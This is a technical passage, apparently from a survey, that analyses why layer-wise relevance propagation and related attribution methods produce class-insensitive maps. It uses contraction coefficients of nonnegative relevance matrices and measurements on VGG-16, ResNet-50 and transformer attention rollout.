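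The coefficient limits how much of a difference survives one layer. Let $u$ and $u'$ be two ways of distributing one unit of relevance over a layer, and let $d$ be half their L1 distance. It is possible to place two walkers according to $u$ and $u'$ so that they stand on different units only with probability $d$. Walkers on the same unit stay together, and walkers on different units miss each other in the next step with a probability of at most $\tau(Z)$. So in the next layer down, they are apart with a probability of at most $\tau(Z)\,d$, which gives

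$$\tfrac12\|Zu-Zu'\|_1\;\le\;\tau(Z)\;\tfrac12\|u-u'\|_1 .$$

Applying this layer by layer shows that the coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients. Bengio and Frasconi take this property from Seneta's 1981 book on nonnegative matrices.

This yields a guarantee for a network of any depth. Take two z+ maps of the same photograph, for different classes or for networks with different weights above layer $l$, and divide each by its logit so that it adds up to one. If $p$ and $p'$ are the results, then

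$$\tfrac12\|p-p'\|_1\;\le\;\tau(Z_1^+)\,\tau(Z_2^+)\cdots\tau(Z_l^+) .$$

The left side is the share of the relevance that would have to move to turn one map into the other. The right side contains only the layers that the two networks have in common. The bound does not require an infinite sequence or any assumption about a limit, and anyone with the network and the photograph can in principle compute it.

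Comparing every pair of columns would be slow in a layer with thousands of units, but an upper bound on the coefficient is faster to compute. *Soft Separation for Adaptive Robust Optimization* proves that if every column is at least $\gamma$ times some fixed distribution, the coefficient is at most $1-\gamma$. The largest such $\gamma$ is the sum of each row's smallest entry, which can be computed in one pass through the matrix.

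### Where the columns fail to merge

The assumption that the matrices approach a limit has no direct meaning for a network with sixteen layers. In the theorem, it prevents the mixing from dying out as the sequence goes on. Bengio and Frasconi write that the product approaches rank one whenever every coefficient is below 1, but this condition is not sufficient. Let layer $t$ have the columns $(1-\epsilon_t,\epsilon_t)$ and $(\epsilon_t,1-\epsilon_t)$ with $\epsilon_t=1/(2(t+1)^2)$. Each coefficient is then $1-1/(t+1)^2$, which is below 1, but the product of all of them is one half, so half the difference between the two starting points remains after infinitely many layers. The theorem excludes this case because the matrices approach the identity matrix, whose columns are orthogonal. If every coefficient is below some fixed number smaller than 1, the columns merge whether or not the matrices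 have a limit.

Two orthogonal columns have no overlap, which makes the coefficient exactly 1. Makur and Zheng (2015), in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*, treat such matrices as noisy communication channels and give the same condition for rectangular ones. The coefficient is below 1 exactly when no two inputs have orthogonal output distributions. Inputs with orthogonal output distributions never produce the same output, so they can always be told apart.

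The last layer of the small two-class network used earlier to compare the rules is such a case. Under the z+ rule, the two classes send their relevance to different hidden units, so this layer has a coefficient of 1. The first layer's coefficient, counting only the active units, is 2/3. The two classes' maps, rescaled to sum to one, are $(1/3,2/3)$ and $(1,0)$. They differ by 2/3, the largest difference the bound allows.

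Orthogonal columns are much less likely in a wide fully connected layer. If the signs of the weights were independent and equally likely, two units would share no positive contributor with probability $(3/4)^K$, where $K$ is the number of active units below them. For two active units the probability is 56%, and for a hundred it is about $3\times10^{-13}$. Sixt and colleagues state that the matrices of fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions. In convolutional layers, however, two units far apart in the image share no inputs.

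VGG-16's max-pooling matrices always have orthogonal columns, because the pooling windows do not overlap. Such a matrix, whose entries are all zeros and ones, never merges two walkers or separates merged ones, so pooling delays the merging but does not undo it. Bengio and Frasconi reach the same conclusion for sequences: only transitions with probabilities of 0 or 1 preserve all information about the starting state.

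A coefficient of 1 in single layers does not prevent merging over several layers. Take

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac14&\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\0&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two columns of $Z$ are orthogonal, but those of $Z^2$ overlap by 1/4, so $Z^2$ has a coefficient of 3/4. The bound therefore improves if we multiply neighbouring layers into blocks before taking the coefficients.

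The difference between classes persists at any depth if the network consists of separate parts with no connections between them. Walkers in different parts can never meet, so columns merge only within each part, and the product approaches a matrix with as many different columns as there are parts. Bengio and Frasconi also describe chains that move through groups of states in a fixed cycle, where the starting group can be identified after any number of steps but the exact starting state cannot. In their simulations with eight states, sparse connections slowed the merging, and only cyclic chains avoided it. When all states were connected with random probabilities, the starting points were nearly indistinguishable after four steps.

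A zero column belongs to a unit with no positive contributions. Most such units in a ReLU network are inactive. They receive no relevance because they contributed nothing to the layer above, so one can leave them out of the matrix, as Gibaru and Nyiri do. An active unit always has a positive contribution from some input or from its bias. The output unit of a class with a negative logit can have no positive contributions, in which case the z+ rule divides by zero.

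Networks whose hidden values can be negative have a more serious version of this problem. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier, has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Where both are negative, the sum has no positive contributions for the z+ rule to pass relevance to, so the relevance disappears. Gibaru and Nyiri measured a median loss of 45% of the logit. They fix this by dividing the relevance of such a unit in proportion to its negative contributions. These shares are again nonnegative and add up to one, so the argument about merging columns also applies to the repaired rule.

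### Simulated chains the size of VGG-16

To see how many layers the merging takes, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices sized like VGG-16's layers, starting from the last layer as the backward pass does. They treated each convolution as if its filters covered a single position, so a layer with 256 filters in and 128 out became a 256 by 128 matrix. They drew the entries from a normal distribution. In one kind of chain they replaced the negative entries with zeros, which makes about half of each matrix zero, and in another they took absolute values. They measured the median cosine similarity between the columns of the product.

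The gap between this similarity and 1 shrank exponentially with the number of matrices, and only slightly more slowly when half the entries were zero. After seven matrices, the columns were equal to within rounding error. In a sixteen-layer network, the columns of such a product would become equal less than halfway through the backward pass.

A rough calculation shows why the columns become parallel so quickly. Two columns of a wide random matrix with its negative entries set to zero have a cosine similarity of about $1/\pi$, like the random fc1 weight vectors earlier. Multiplying by another such matrix replaces each column with a weighted sum of hundreds of columns, whose random differences largely average out. With $N$ units in a layer, each multiplication shrinks the gap between the cosine similarity and 1 by a factor of about $(\pi-1)/N$, which is about 1/240 for 512 units. After seven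 such matrices, the gap is roughly $10^{-14}$, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

The contraction coefficient gives a much weaker guarantee for the same chain. For very wide matrices of this kind it approaches $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, so the bound allows 9% of the relevance to remain on different pixels after seven matrices, and 0.4% after sixteen. The coefficient assumes the worst case at every layer, in which all the relevance sits on one unit. After a single random matrix, the relevance has spread over hundreds of units, so merging is far faster than the bound requires.

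The simulated matrices differ from real relevance matrices in ways that favour merging. The simulation treats each filter as a single position, so it shows how channels mix but not how relevance spreads across an image. The median describes a typical pair of columns, while the theorem is about the worst pair. Most importantly, the random entries are independent and of similar size, whereas a trained unit may get most of its positive input from a few strongly active units and pass nearly all its relevance back to them. If two units rely on different inputs, their columns overlap little, and the layer's coefficient is close to 1.

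## How far real networks and methods converge

Multiplying a vector by random matrices the size of VGG-16's layers removes all trace of the starting vector within seven steps. Trained matrices could behave differently, and several modified methods do not multiply nonnegative matrices. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured convergence in trained networks.

### Two random vectors

They named their measure cosine similarity convergence (CSC). Choose a layer $k$ and replace its relevance with a vector $v_1$ of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Send it back under the method's own rules, do the same with a second random vector $v_2$, and compare the two signals at every layer $l$ below:

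$$\mathrm{CSC}_l=s_{\cos}\big(r_l(v_1),\,r_l(v_2)\big),$$

where $r_l(v)$ is the signal that reaches layer $l$ when layer $k$ starts from $v$. Two random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost perpendicular, so the similarity starts near 0. If its size rises to 1 on the way down, the backward pass has erased the difference between the two starting points.

A matrix of rank one, $C=c\,\gamma^T$, turns any $v$ into $(\gamma^Tv)\,c$. Sixt and colleagues write that the cosine similarity between two outputs is then 1, but it can also be −1, because $\gamma^Tv$ can be negative. Under the z+ rule, $\gamma^Tv$ is the sum of the random entries of $v$, which is negative half the time, so the reported medians near 1 presumably leave out the sign.

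The standard test for rank one uses singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value, so the ratio of the largest to the second largest, $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, measures how close a matrix is to rank one. Computing this ratio takes more computation than CSC, which needs only two backward passes. The relevance matrices depend on the activations, so the whole matrix, which has 150,528 rows for VGG-16, must be built again for each image.

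The two measures are closely related. Suppose only the first two singular values matter and their ratio is $q$. The signal from a random vector then has a component $\sigma_1\xi_1$ along the main direction and $\sigma_2\xi_2$ along the other, where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are independent standard normal numbers, so it deviates from the main direction by an angle with tangent $\xi_2/(q\,\xi_1)$. For two random vectors, the median size of the cosine similarity works out at about

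$$1-\frac{2}{q^2}.$$

A median of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a ratio of about 14, and a median of 0.999999 to about 1,400.

For the z+ rule, random vectors are a harder test of convergence than real classes. Real relevance for one class has the same sign everywhere, so nothing cancels in $\gamma^Tv$. A random vector's positive and negative entries mostly cancel, which makes the part of the signal that all starting vectors share smaller relative to the rest.

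The measurement is less strict in convolutional layers, where Sixt and colleagues compute a separate similarity at each grid position, over the channels there. A value of 1 at every position means that the pattern within each position no longer depends on the starting values, but the relative brightness of different positions still could. At the pixels, each position has only three numbers, one per colour, and vectors this short easily line up by chance. Two random vectors with three entries have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for vectors with 64 entries. Their histograms therefore show the first convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

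### Three networks and 200 photographs

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The small network has four convolutional layers with 32, 64, 128 and 128 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 1,024 and 10 units. The researchers used 200 validation images and five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 backward paths.

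They also compared finished maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and equals 1 for identical images. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, and the original map with maps from networks whose weights they had randomized, starting at the last layer.

The methods fell into two groups. In one group, the map for a random class was almost the same as the map for the correct class, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The same groups appeared when Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights, and the first group's maps stayed close to the originals even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized. The methods split the same way on ResNet-50.

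The CSC results were consistent with these comparisons. Every method except the z-rule and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99. DeepLIFT measures contributions relative to a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. The CIFAR-10 network has only four convolutional and two fully connected layers, yet its median for the z+ rule exceeded 0.999999, so convergence does not require a deep network.

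The "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" maps are almost identical. After Sixt and colleagues rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371. Even if that figure is an average per pixel rather than a sum, the maps differ on average by less than 0.04% of the brightness range.

PatternAttribution maps can reverse sign after randomization, as z+ rule maps do. Randomizing the weights of fc3 in VGG-16 turned the red areas of the PatternAttribution map blue and the blue areas red. The SSIM results for randomized weights don't reflect such reversals, because Sixt and colleagues compared each map with both the original and its inverse and kept the higher score.

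The theory behind these measurements is uneven:

| Method | Measured convergence | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Among the fastest | Proved in the limit, for nonnegative columns that sum to one |
| PatternNet | Among the fastest | Partial argument from the data's covariance |
| PatternAttribution | Slower, still exponential | No proof; singular values of one set of patterns |
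| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | At least 0.99 | No proof; the matrices have entries of both signs |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 | No proof |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet | At least 0.99 | Image recovery, proved for random weights; DeconvNet also needs pooling |
| RectGrad | At least 0.99 | No proof |

For guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad, a high CSC shows only that different random starts lead to the same map. It does not show that a matrix has rank one, because the gates depend on the signal and so no fixed matrix exists. Users of the map face the same problem as with a rank-one matrix, but the cause is different.

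### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues introduced PatternNet and PatternAttribution in 2018. Both methods assume that the input to a layer is a sum of signal and noise, $h=s+d$, and that a unit's weights do not point along the signal, because they also have to cancel the noise. Each unit $i$ therefore gets a pattern, an estimate of the direction of its signal:

$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w_i}{w_i^T\,\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w_i}.$$

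Here $w_i$ is the unit's weight vector and $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the layer's inputs vary together across photographs. PatternNet uses patterns instead of weights in the backward pass, so the columns of its backward matrices are the vectors $a_i$. These vectors can contain negative numbers, so the theorem on nonnegative matrices does not apply.

Sixt and colleagues explain the convergence by comparing the formula with power iteration, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales it, which turns the vector toward that direction. A pattern is a weight vector after one such step.

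One step can make perpendicular vectors nearly parallel. If a layer has two uncorrelated inputs with variances 10 and 1, the perpendicular weight vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have patterns $(10,1)/11$ and $(10,-1)/11$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A unit with weights $(0,1)$ is an exception. Its pattern is also $(0,1)$, because its weights have no component along the main direction for the step to enlarge.

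In VGG-16, the first singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second in almost every layer. A ratio of six in one layer does not erase the influence of the vector the backward pass starts from, but the ratios can multiply over many layers. This happens only if the layers are aligned, meaning that the direction one matrix produces most strongly is the one that the next matrix in the backward pass stretches most.

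The power iteration argument has another gap. In the version for active units, each unit has its own covariance matrix, computed only from inputs that activate it. The patterns approach a common direction only if these matrices have similar main directions. Sixt and colleagues' singular values and CSC results suggest that the matrices do in VGG-16, but the formula does not guarantee it.

Convergence may even suit PatternNet's purpose. Sixt and colleagues point out that a method meant to recover the signal in the data might be expected to converge to the single direction of that signal. The resulting picture would show what the input contains, but not why the network preferred one class to another.

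PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern by the weights, entry by entry, so the backward matrix has columns $w_i\odot a_i$, where $\odot$ stands for this product. The entries of each column add up to $w_i^Ta_i$, which is 1 by the definition of the pattern. If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, the pattern is $w_i/\|w_i\|^2$ and the column becomes

$$\frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_k w_{ik}^2},$$

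which is the squared-weight rule that Deep Taylor Decomposition uses for unbounded inputs. In this special case the matrices are nonnegative and the theorem applies.

Real activations are correlated, so some matrix entries can be negative. Columns that sum to one then don't guarantee convergence. For example, the columns of the matrix with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$ sum to one, but the matrix multiplies the difference between two starting points, $(1,-1)$, by 3 instead of shrinking it.

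Sixt and colleagues could not derive convergence for PatternAttribution from known results on entrywise products. They instead measured the ratio of the first singular value to the second, which was considerably larger for $W\odot A$ than for the weights alone. To test alignment, they then combined each matrix with its neighbour. The ratio shrank for the plain weights but grew in some layers for PatternAttribution. This fits the slower but still exponential convergence in the CSC measurements. They acknowledge that all of these results come from a single set of patterns.

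### Six relevance rules in 2026

Gibaru and Nyiri measured class dependence again in November 2026, with a different statistic and some new rules. For 50 photographs, they computed VGG-16's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up, then calculated the rank correlation between the maps' absolute values. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance.

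The six rules include the z-rule, the z+ rule and a version of the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ that has been corrected to conserve relevance at every unit. In the activity-weighted rule, each unit splits its relevance between positive and negative contributors without changing the relevance's sign, and more active units give a larger share to the positive ones. Sinkhorn relevance propagation adjusts the flow through all connections at once, keeping it close to the forward contributions while conserving relevance. Its signed version also counts negative contributions as evidence against the class.

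The table also gives each rule's share of negative relevance and a faithfulness score, both measured on 200 photographs. To compute the score, Gibaru and Nyiri blur patches of each photograph in order of relevance. The score is higher if blurring the most relevant patches first does more damage than blurring the least relevant first. A random map scores −0.001.

| Rule | Rank correlation, top two classes | Negative relevance | Faithfulness |
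|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 0.76 | 50% | 0.053 |
| z+ rule | 1.00 | 0% | 0.431 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 0.431 |
| Activity-weighted rule | 1.00 | 0% | 0.419 |
| Sinkhorn relevance propagation | 1.00 | 0% | 0.329 |
| Sinkhorn, signed version | 1.00 | 2% | 0.427 |

The 0.76 for the z-rule overstates how similar its maps are, because absolute values hide differences in sign. In the small two-class network used to compare the rules, the z-rule maps were $(-1,3)$ and $(7,-6)$, which have a cosine similarity of −0.86, but their absolute values, $(1,3)$ and $(7,6)$, have a similarity of +0.86. The two z-rule maps also share a factor, since each is the gradient multiplied by the same pixel values.

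Sinkhorn relevance propagation goes beyond the theorem because its adjustment takes each class's own logit into account. Its shares therefore depend on the class, and no single matrix produces the maps for all classes. The pixel ranking is still the same for the top two classes. With the alpha-beta rule, a fifth of the relevance is negative, but this does not make the ranking depend on the class, which confirms the 2020 result.

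Gibaru and Nyiri say the rankings are identical because the class enters only through the output layer, whereas the z-rule depends on the class through the gradient. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the class affects only the starting vector in the z-rule too. The z-rule's maps still differ between classes because the layers below preserve the difference between starting vectors.

Class-insensitive maps can pass a common faithfulness test. The z+ rule scores 0.431, while the z-rule, which does depend on the class, scores 0.053. Gibaru and Nyiri note that maps covering the object do well on this test. Blurring a dog lowers the network's score for "dog" whichever class the map was supposed to explain. The test also uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, within which the z-rule's alternating positive and negative values largely cancel.

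### How the architecture changes the mixing

The random walk picture helps compare architectures, because the type of layer determines how soon two walkers can meet. A fully connected layer mixes all its neurons, since two walkers can meet in one step wherever they are.

A 1 by 1 convolution combines the channels at one position and never looks at its neighbours. A walker can change channel there but not position. For two positions, the relevance matrix and a long product of such matrices look like this:

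$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}A_1&0\\0&A_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_k\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}c_1\gamma_1^T&0\\0&c_2\gamma_2^T\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each block converges by itself. Later layers can still change how much relevance each position gets, and so the map's local brightness, but the pattern within a position is always a multiple of $c_1$ or $c_2$. CSC is computed one position at a time, so it indicates full convergence.

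Convolutions with larger filters overlap, so convergence can spread. With 3 by 3 filters, a walker can move one position in any direction at each layer, so two walkers at opposite corners of a 7 by 7 grid can meet after three layers. Meeting would take seven layers on a 14 by 14 grid and 112 on VGG-16's first grid, which is 224 by 224. These are minimums, and most meetings take longer. Global convergence is therefore slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, and it happens mainly in the later layers, where the grids are small.

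Sixt and colleagues found considerable global convergence in ResNet-50's last group of convolutional layers, which works on a 7 by 7 grid, even though the network has only one fully connected layer. The network averages each channel over all 49 grid positions before computing the class scores, which contributes to the convergence because the weight from a channel to a class is the same at every position. ResNet-50's maps converged globally even when Sixt and colleagues used the z-rule in the fully connected layer. In VGG-16, the same change let the later layers alter the coarse local brightness of the map but not its details.

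### Residual connections

The residual, or skip, connections in ResNet-50 give each block the form $h_{l+1}=h_l+g(h_l)$. Sixt and colleagues write the derivative of such a block as $I+G$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$ is the derivative of $g$. The backward pass is still a product of matrices, but each matrix includes an identity term that passes the signal back without mixing its components.

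For the z+ rule, one can work out the effect from how relevance divides at the sum. Suppose unit $j$ sends a share $s_j$ of its relevance along the skip connection and the rest through the block, where $b_j$ describes how the block distributes it. The column for unit $j$ is then

$$s_j\,e_j+(1-s_j)\,b_j,$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This column is nonnegative and sums to one, so the argument about merging columns still applies. Only the speed changes. With equal shares, $s_j=\tfrac12$, two columns in a wide layer always keep about half of their difference, because half of each column's relevance stays on its own unit.

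Over many blocks, however, the unmixed part shrinks. The product expands into a sum over paths, one for each combination of skipping or entering the blocks, and only one path skips them all. If relevance split equally between skipping and entering at each of ResNet-50's sixteen residual blocks, that path would carry $2^{-16}$ of the relevance, or 0.0015%. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) gives a similar explanation for transformers: each skip connection leaves a matrix out of the product, and the shorter product approaches rank one more slowly.

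### Attention rollout

Transformers represent an input as a set of tokens, such as image patches, words or columns of a table. Each attention layer updates a token using a weighted average over all tokens. The weights form a matrix $A$ with no negative entries whose rows sum to one. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, explains a transformer by multiplying the matrices $\tfrac12(I+A)$ of all its layers, where $I$ represents the skip connection. It does not modify backpropagation, but the same mathematics applies as for the z+ rule, with rows in place of columns. The contraction coefficient of the product measures how much the output tokens still differ in which input tokens they draw on.

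Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained transformers with 3 to 20 attention layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. The coefficient of the product was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. If every attention matrix had mixed the tokens completely, the skip connections would still have left $2^{-3}=0.125$, $2^{-11}=0.00049$ and $2^{-20}=0.00000095$. The trained networks were close to the fastest convergence this argument predicts. Their accuracy hardly changed with depth.

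Image transformers converge more slowly. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, measured three sizes of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, on 512 photographs. The averaged product had coefficients of 0.093 and 0.075 for the two 12-layer models and 0.0022 for the 24-layer model. Averaging over photographs can only lower the coefficient, so the products for single photographs may be further from rank one.

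Rola also compared these values with the upper bounds obtained by multiplying the individual layers' coefficients. The bounds were 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065, five to thirty times too large, even though the estimate for each layer was exact in almost every case. In the simulated VGG-16 chains, products also converged much faster than the coefficients of their factors imply.

Rollout maps ignore the class because no class logit enters the calculation, not because of convergence. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates how much each token contributes "regardless of which class logit is highest". The map would therefore be the same for every class even in a network with one layer. Convergence removes the influence of the later attention layers and the differences between output tokens.

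Rola also urges caution based on DINOv2. The model's patch features are good enough to outline objects and estimate depth pixel by pixel, so the patches must remain distinct, even though a product so close to rank one suggests that they all end up with nearly the same representation. Rollout omits the layers that process each token separately, the normalization steps, and the matrices that transform a token's content before averaging. It also fixes the weight of the skip connection at one half. Whatever keeps the patches distinct must lie in what rollout leaves out.

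## What negative relevance preserves

In the 2020 measurements, only the z-rule and DeepLIFT kept two different starting vectors apart all the way down the network. Both pass negative relevance as well as positive, and two units are enough to see what difference that makes. Suppose one unit receives contributions of 3 and −1 from the two units below it, and its neighbour receives −1 and 3. Each sum is 2, so the z-rule divides one unit of relevance according to the columns of

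$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $S$ sum to one, as they do under the z+ rule, but $S$ turns the difference between two classes, $(1,-1)$, into $(2,-2)$. The gap doubles at every layer, whereas the nonnegative matrix in the earlier ten-layer example shrank it to 0.3 of its size. Nonnegative shares that sum to one can never widen the gap, but here the absolute values of the shares in each column add up to 2, so the gap can grow.

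| Layers | Map for the first class | Map for the second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.60 |
| 2 | (2.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 2.5) | −0.88 |
| 5 | (16.5, −15.5) | (−15.5, 16.5) | −0.998 |
| 10 | (512.5, −511.5) | (−511.5, 512.5) | −0.999998 |

Errors also double at each layer. If 0.01 of the relevance is assigned to the wrong unit at the top, the error grows to about 10 at each pixel after ten layers, even though the map still adds up to 1.

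Gibaru and Nyiri measured this kind of sensitivity in VGG-16. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, which hardly changed the logits but switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU units and changed which input was the maximum in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The z-rule map changed by 1.5%, and the z+ map by 0.06%. A ReLU unit that is about to switch on has almost no activation, but it may have large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. The z-rule divides the unit's tiny relevance by the equally tiny sum of these contributions, so a finite amount of positive and negative relevance appears the moment the unit becomes active, which doesn't happen with the z+ rule.

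In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) had earlier attributed the noise to the small sums, because they amplify contributions of both signs. Whatever causes the noise, the positive and negative pixels of a z-rule map cancel so thoroughly that bias inputs receive 92% of VGG-16's logit.

### Signed products collapse too, but slowly

After ten layers the two maps in the table are almost exact opposites, so the product of the ten matrices is close to rank one. It turns any starting vector $(a,b)$ into roughly $512\,(a-b)\,(1,-1)$. This chain therefore preserves almost nothing but the difference $a-b$, whereas a long nonnegative chain preserves only the sum $a+b$. The difference is what matters for two classes, but a single number is not enough for 1,000. Even with two classes, plotting absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did for the gradient map, would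 produce practically the same picture for both.

Repeating one matrix is a special case, but independent random matrices behave similarly in the long run. Take a chain of $N\times N$ matrices whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, and follow the angle $\theta$ between two signals. Each matrix multiplies the squared length of a signal by a sum of $N$ squared Gaussians, written $\chi^2_N$. The part of the second signal that is perpendicular to the first has one dimension fewer available, so its squared length grows by only $N-1$ such terms. On average, the logarithm of the sine therefore changes at each layer by

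$$\tfrac12\left(E\ln\chi^2_{N-1}-E\ln\chi^2_N\right)\approx-\frac{1}{2N}.$$

With 512 units per layer, the sine of the angle between two signals shrinks by about 0.1% per layer. Signals that start out perpendicular have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.18 after sixteen layers and would need roughly 2,000 layers to reach 0.99. The forward masks of a ReLU network remove about half of the units, which roughly doubles the rate of shrinkage. With only two units per layer, the sine halves at each layer on average.

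The columns of a product of nonnegative random matrices therefore converge in fewer layers as the layers get wider, while a product of signed matrices needs a number of layers comparable to the width. Sixt and colleagues write that the gradient does not converge to a rank-one matrix. This is true of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 because their chains are too short, but a long enough chain would converge. The calculation assumes independent Gaussian weights, which trained weights are not, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

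### How much negative relevance is enough

On real networks, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ converges and the z-rule does not, even though the gap in the two-unit example would grow faster under the alpha-beta rule. The z-rule doubles the gap at each layer. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the units would have the columns $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, and the gap would triple at each layer. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, it would grow ninefold.

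The two-unit example misleads because it is so narrow. In a wide layer, each column of an alpha-beta matrix has two parts. One is an average share of $1/N$ for every input, which is the same in all columns and merges them. The other is a random part that differs from column to column. If the contributions are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, the gap between the cosine similarity and 1 changes at each layer by a factor of about

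$$\frac{2\pi\left(\beta^2+\beta+\tfrac12\right)-1}{N},$$

provided this is below 1. If it is above 1, the random part outgrows the average share, and the chain behaves like a signed random product. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the factor $(\pi-1)/N$ found earlier for nonnegative matrices.

| Rule | 512 units | 256 units | 128 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
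| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | no convergence |

With $\alpha=2$, the columns still merge quickly at every width in VGG-16. With $\alpha=5$, they merge slowly in the wide layers and stop merging in the first four convolutional layers, which have 64 or 128 filters. In real layers, the columns should merge more slowly than the table implies, because a few strong activations dominate a unit's input and reduce the effective width.

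Simulations by Sixt and colleagues are consistent with this. When they scaled the positive entries of their random matrices by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $\beta$, the chains still converged for $\beta$ below 4, so they tested $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ on trained networks. On VGG-16, this setting converged more weakly and gave noisier maps. Raising $\beta$ far enough to keep class information also brings back the noise the rule was meant to remove.

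The z-rule fits the same formula. Gibaru and Nyiri show that it is an alpha-beta rule in which each unit's $\alpha$ is its positive contributions divided by its total. In a wide layer, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the total is small and $\alpha$ is large. For Gaussian contributions, the median $\alpha$ is about $0.59\sqrt N$, or 13 for 512 inputs. At that width, the factor above reaches 1 when $\alpha$ is about 9.5. Both the median and this threshold grow with the square root of the width, so a typical unit under the z-rule stays above the threshold in any wide layer.

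### DeepLIFT's two streams

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which can treat positive and negative contributions separately at the nonlinearities, so its backward pass carries two streams of relevance.

Sixt and colleagues trace its resistance to convergence to the rule for linear layers, where the streams feed each other. Positive relevance that passes through a negative weight joins the negative stream, and negative relevance that passes through a negative weight joins the positive one. To see the effect, leave out the nonlinearities and split the weights into $W=P-Q$, where $P$ holds the positive weights and $Q$ the sizes of the negative ones. If $p$ is the positive stream and $q$ the size of the negative stream, one layer turns them into

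$$p'=P^Tp+Q^Tq,\qquad q'=P^Tq+Q^Tp .$$

Adding and subtracting these two equations gives

$$p'+q'=(P+Q)^T(p+q),\qquad p'-q'=W^T(p-q).$$

The total amount of relevance, $p+q$, passes through nonnegative matrices, so it tends to lose information about the class. The net relevance, $p-q$, passes through the signed weights, as a gradient does. DeepLIFT's map shows the net relevance, so the part that has lost this information cancels.

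Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation with an ablation of DeepLIFT in which the positive stream used only positive weights and the negative stream only negative ones. The streams could no longer exchange relevance, so each became a separate chain. The positive chain multiplies nonnegative matrices, and the negative chain multiplies matrices without positive entries, any two of which have a nonnegative product. The columns of these matrices do not sum to one, so the corrected theorem does not guarantee convergence. In the measurements, however, the ablated version converged about as fast as the z+ rule and PatternNet. The only irregularity was a similarity of 0 in the first layers of ResNet-50, caused by numerical instability.

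The ablation is also evidence against the explanation of Gu and colleagues, who blame class-insensitivity on ReLU masks and pooling switches that all classes share. (Sixt and colleagues misdescribe this as a claim about missing masks.) The ablation removes only the exchange between the streams, so the network's activations for the photograph, and therefore its masks and switches, stay the same. Yet only one version remains sensitive to the class. Gu and colleagues' own remedy is also evidence against their explanation, because it produces different maps for different classes with the same masks and switches.

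### Repairs that change the top of the network

Several repairs leave the z+ rule in the lower layers and change only what enters them from above. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, discuss a composite rule by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional ones. The maps do change with the class. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers hand down a signed relevance for each of 512 channels at each of 7 by 7 positions. If the chain below has merged the channels at each position $g$, the map for class $k$ is approximately

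$$\text{map}_k\approx\sum_{g} t^k_g\,P_g ,$$

where $P_g$ is a fixed picture of the region below position $g$ and $t^k_g$ is the total relevance that class $k$ places there. Two channels with relevances of 3 and −1 produce the same local picture as two channels with relevances of 1 and 1, because both pairs add up to 2. The class therefore controls 49 numbers out of 25,088.

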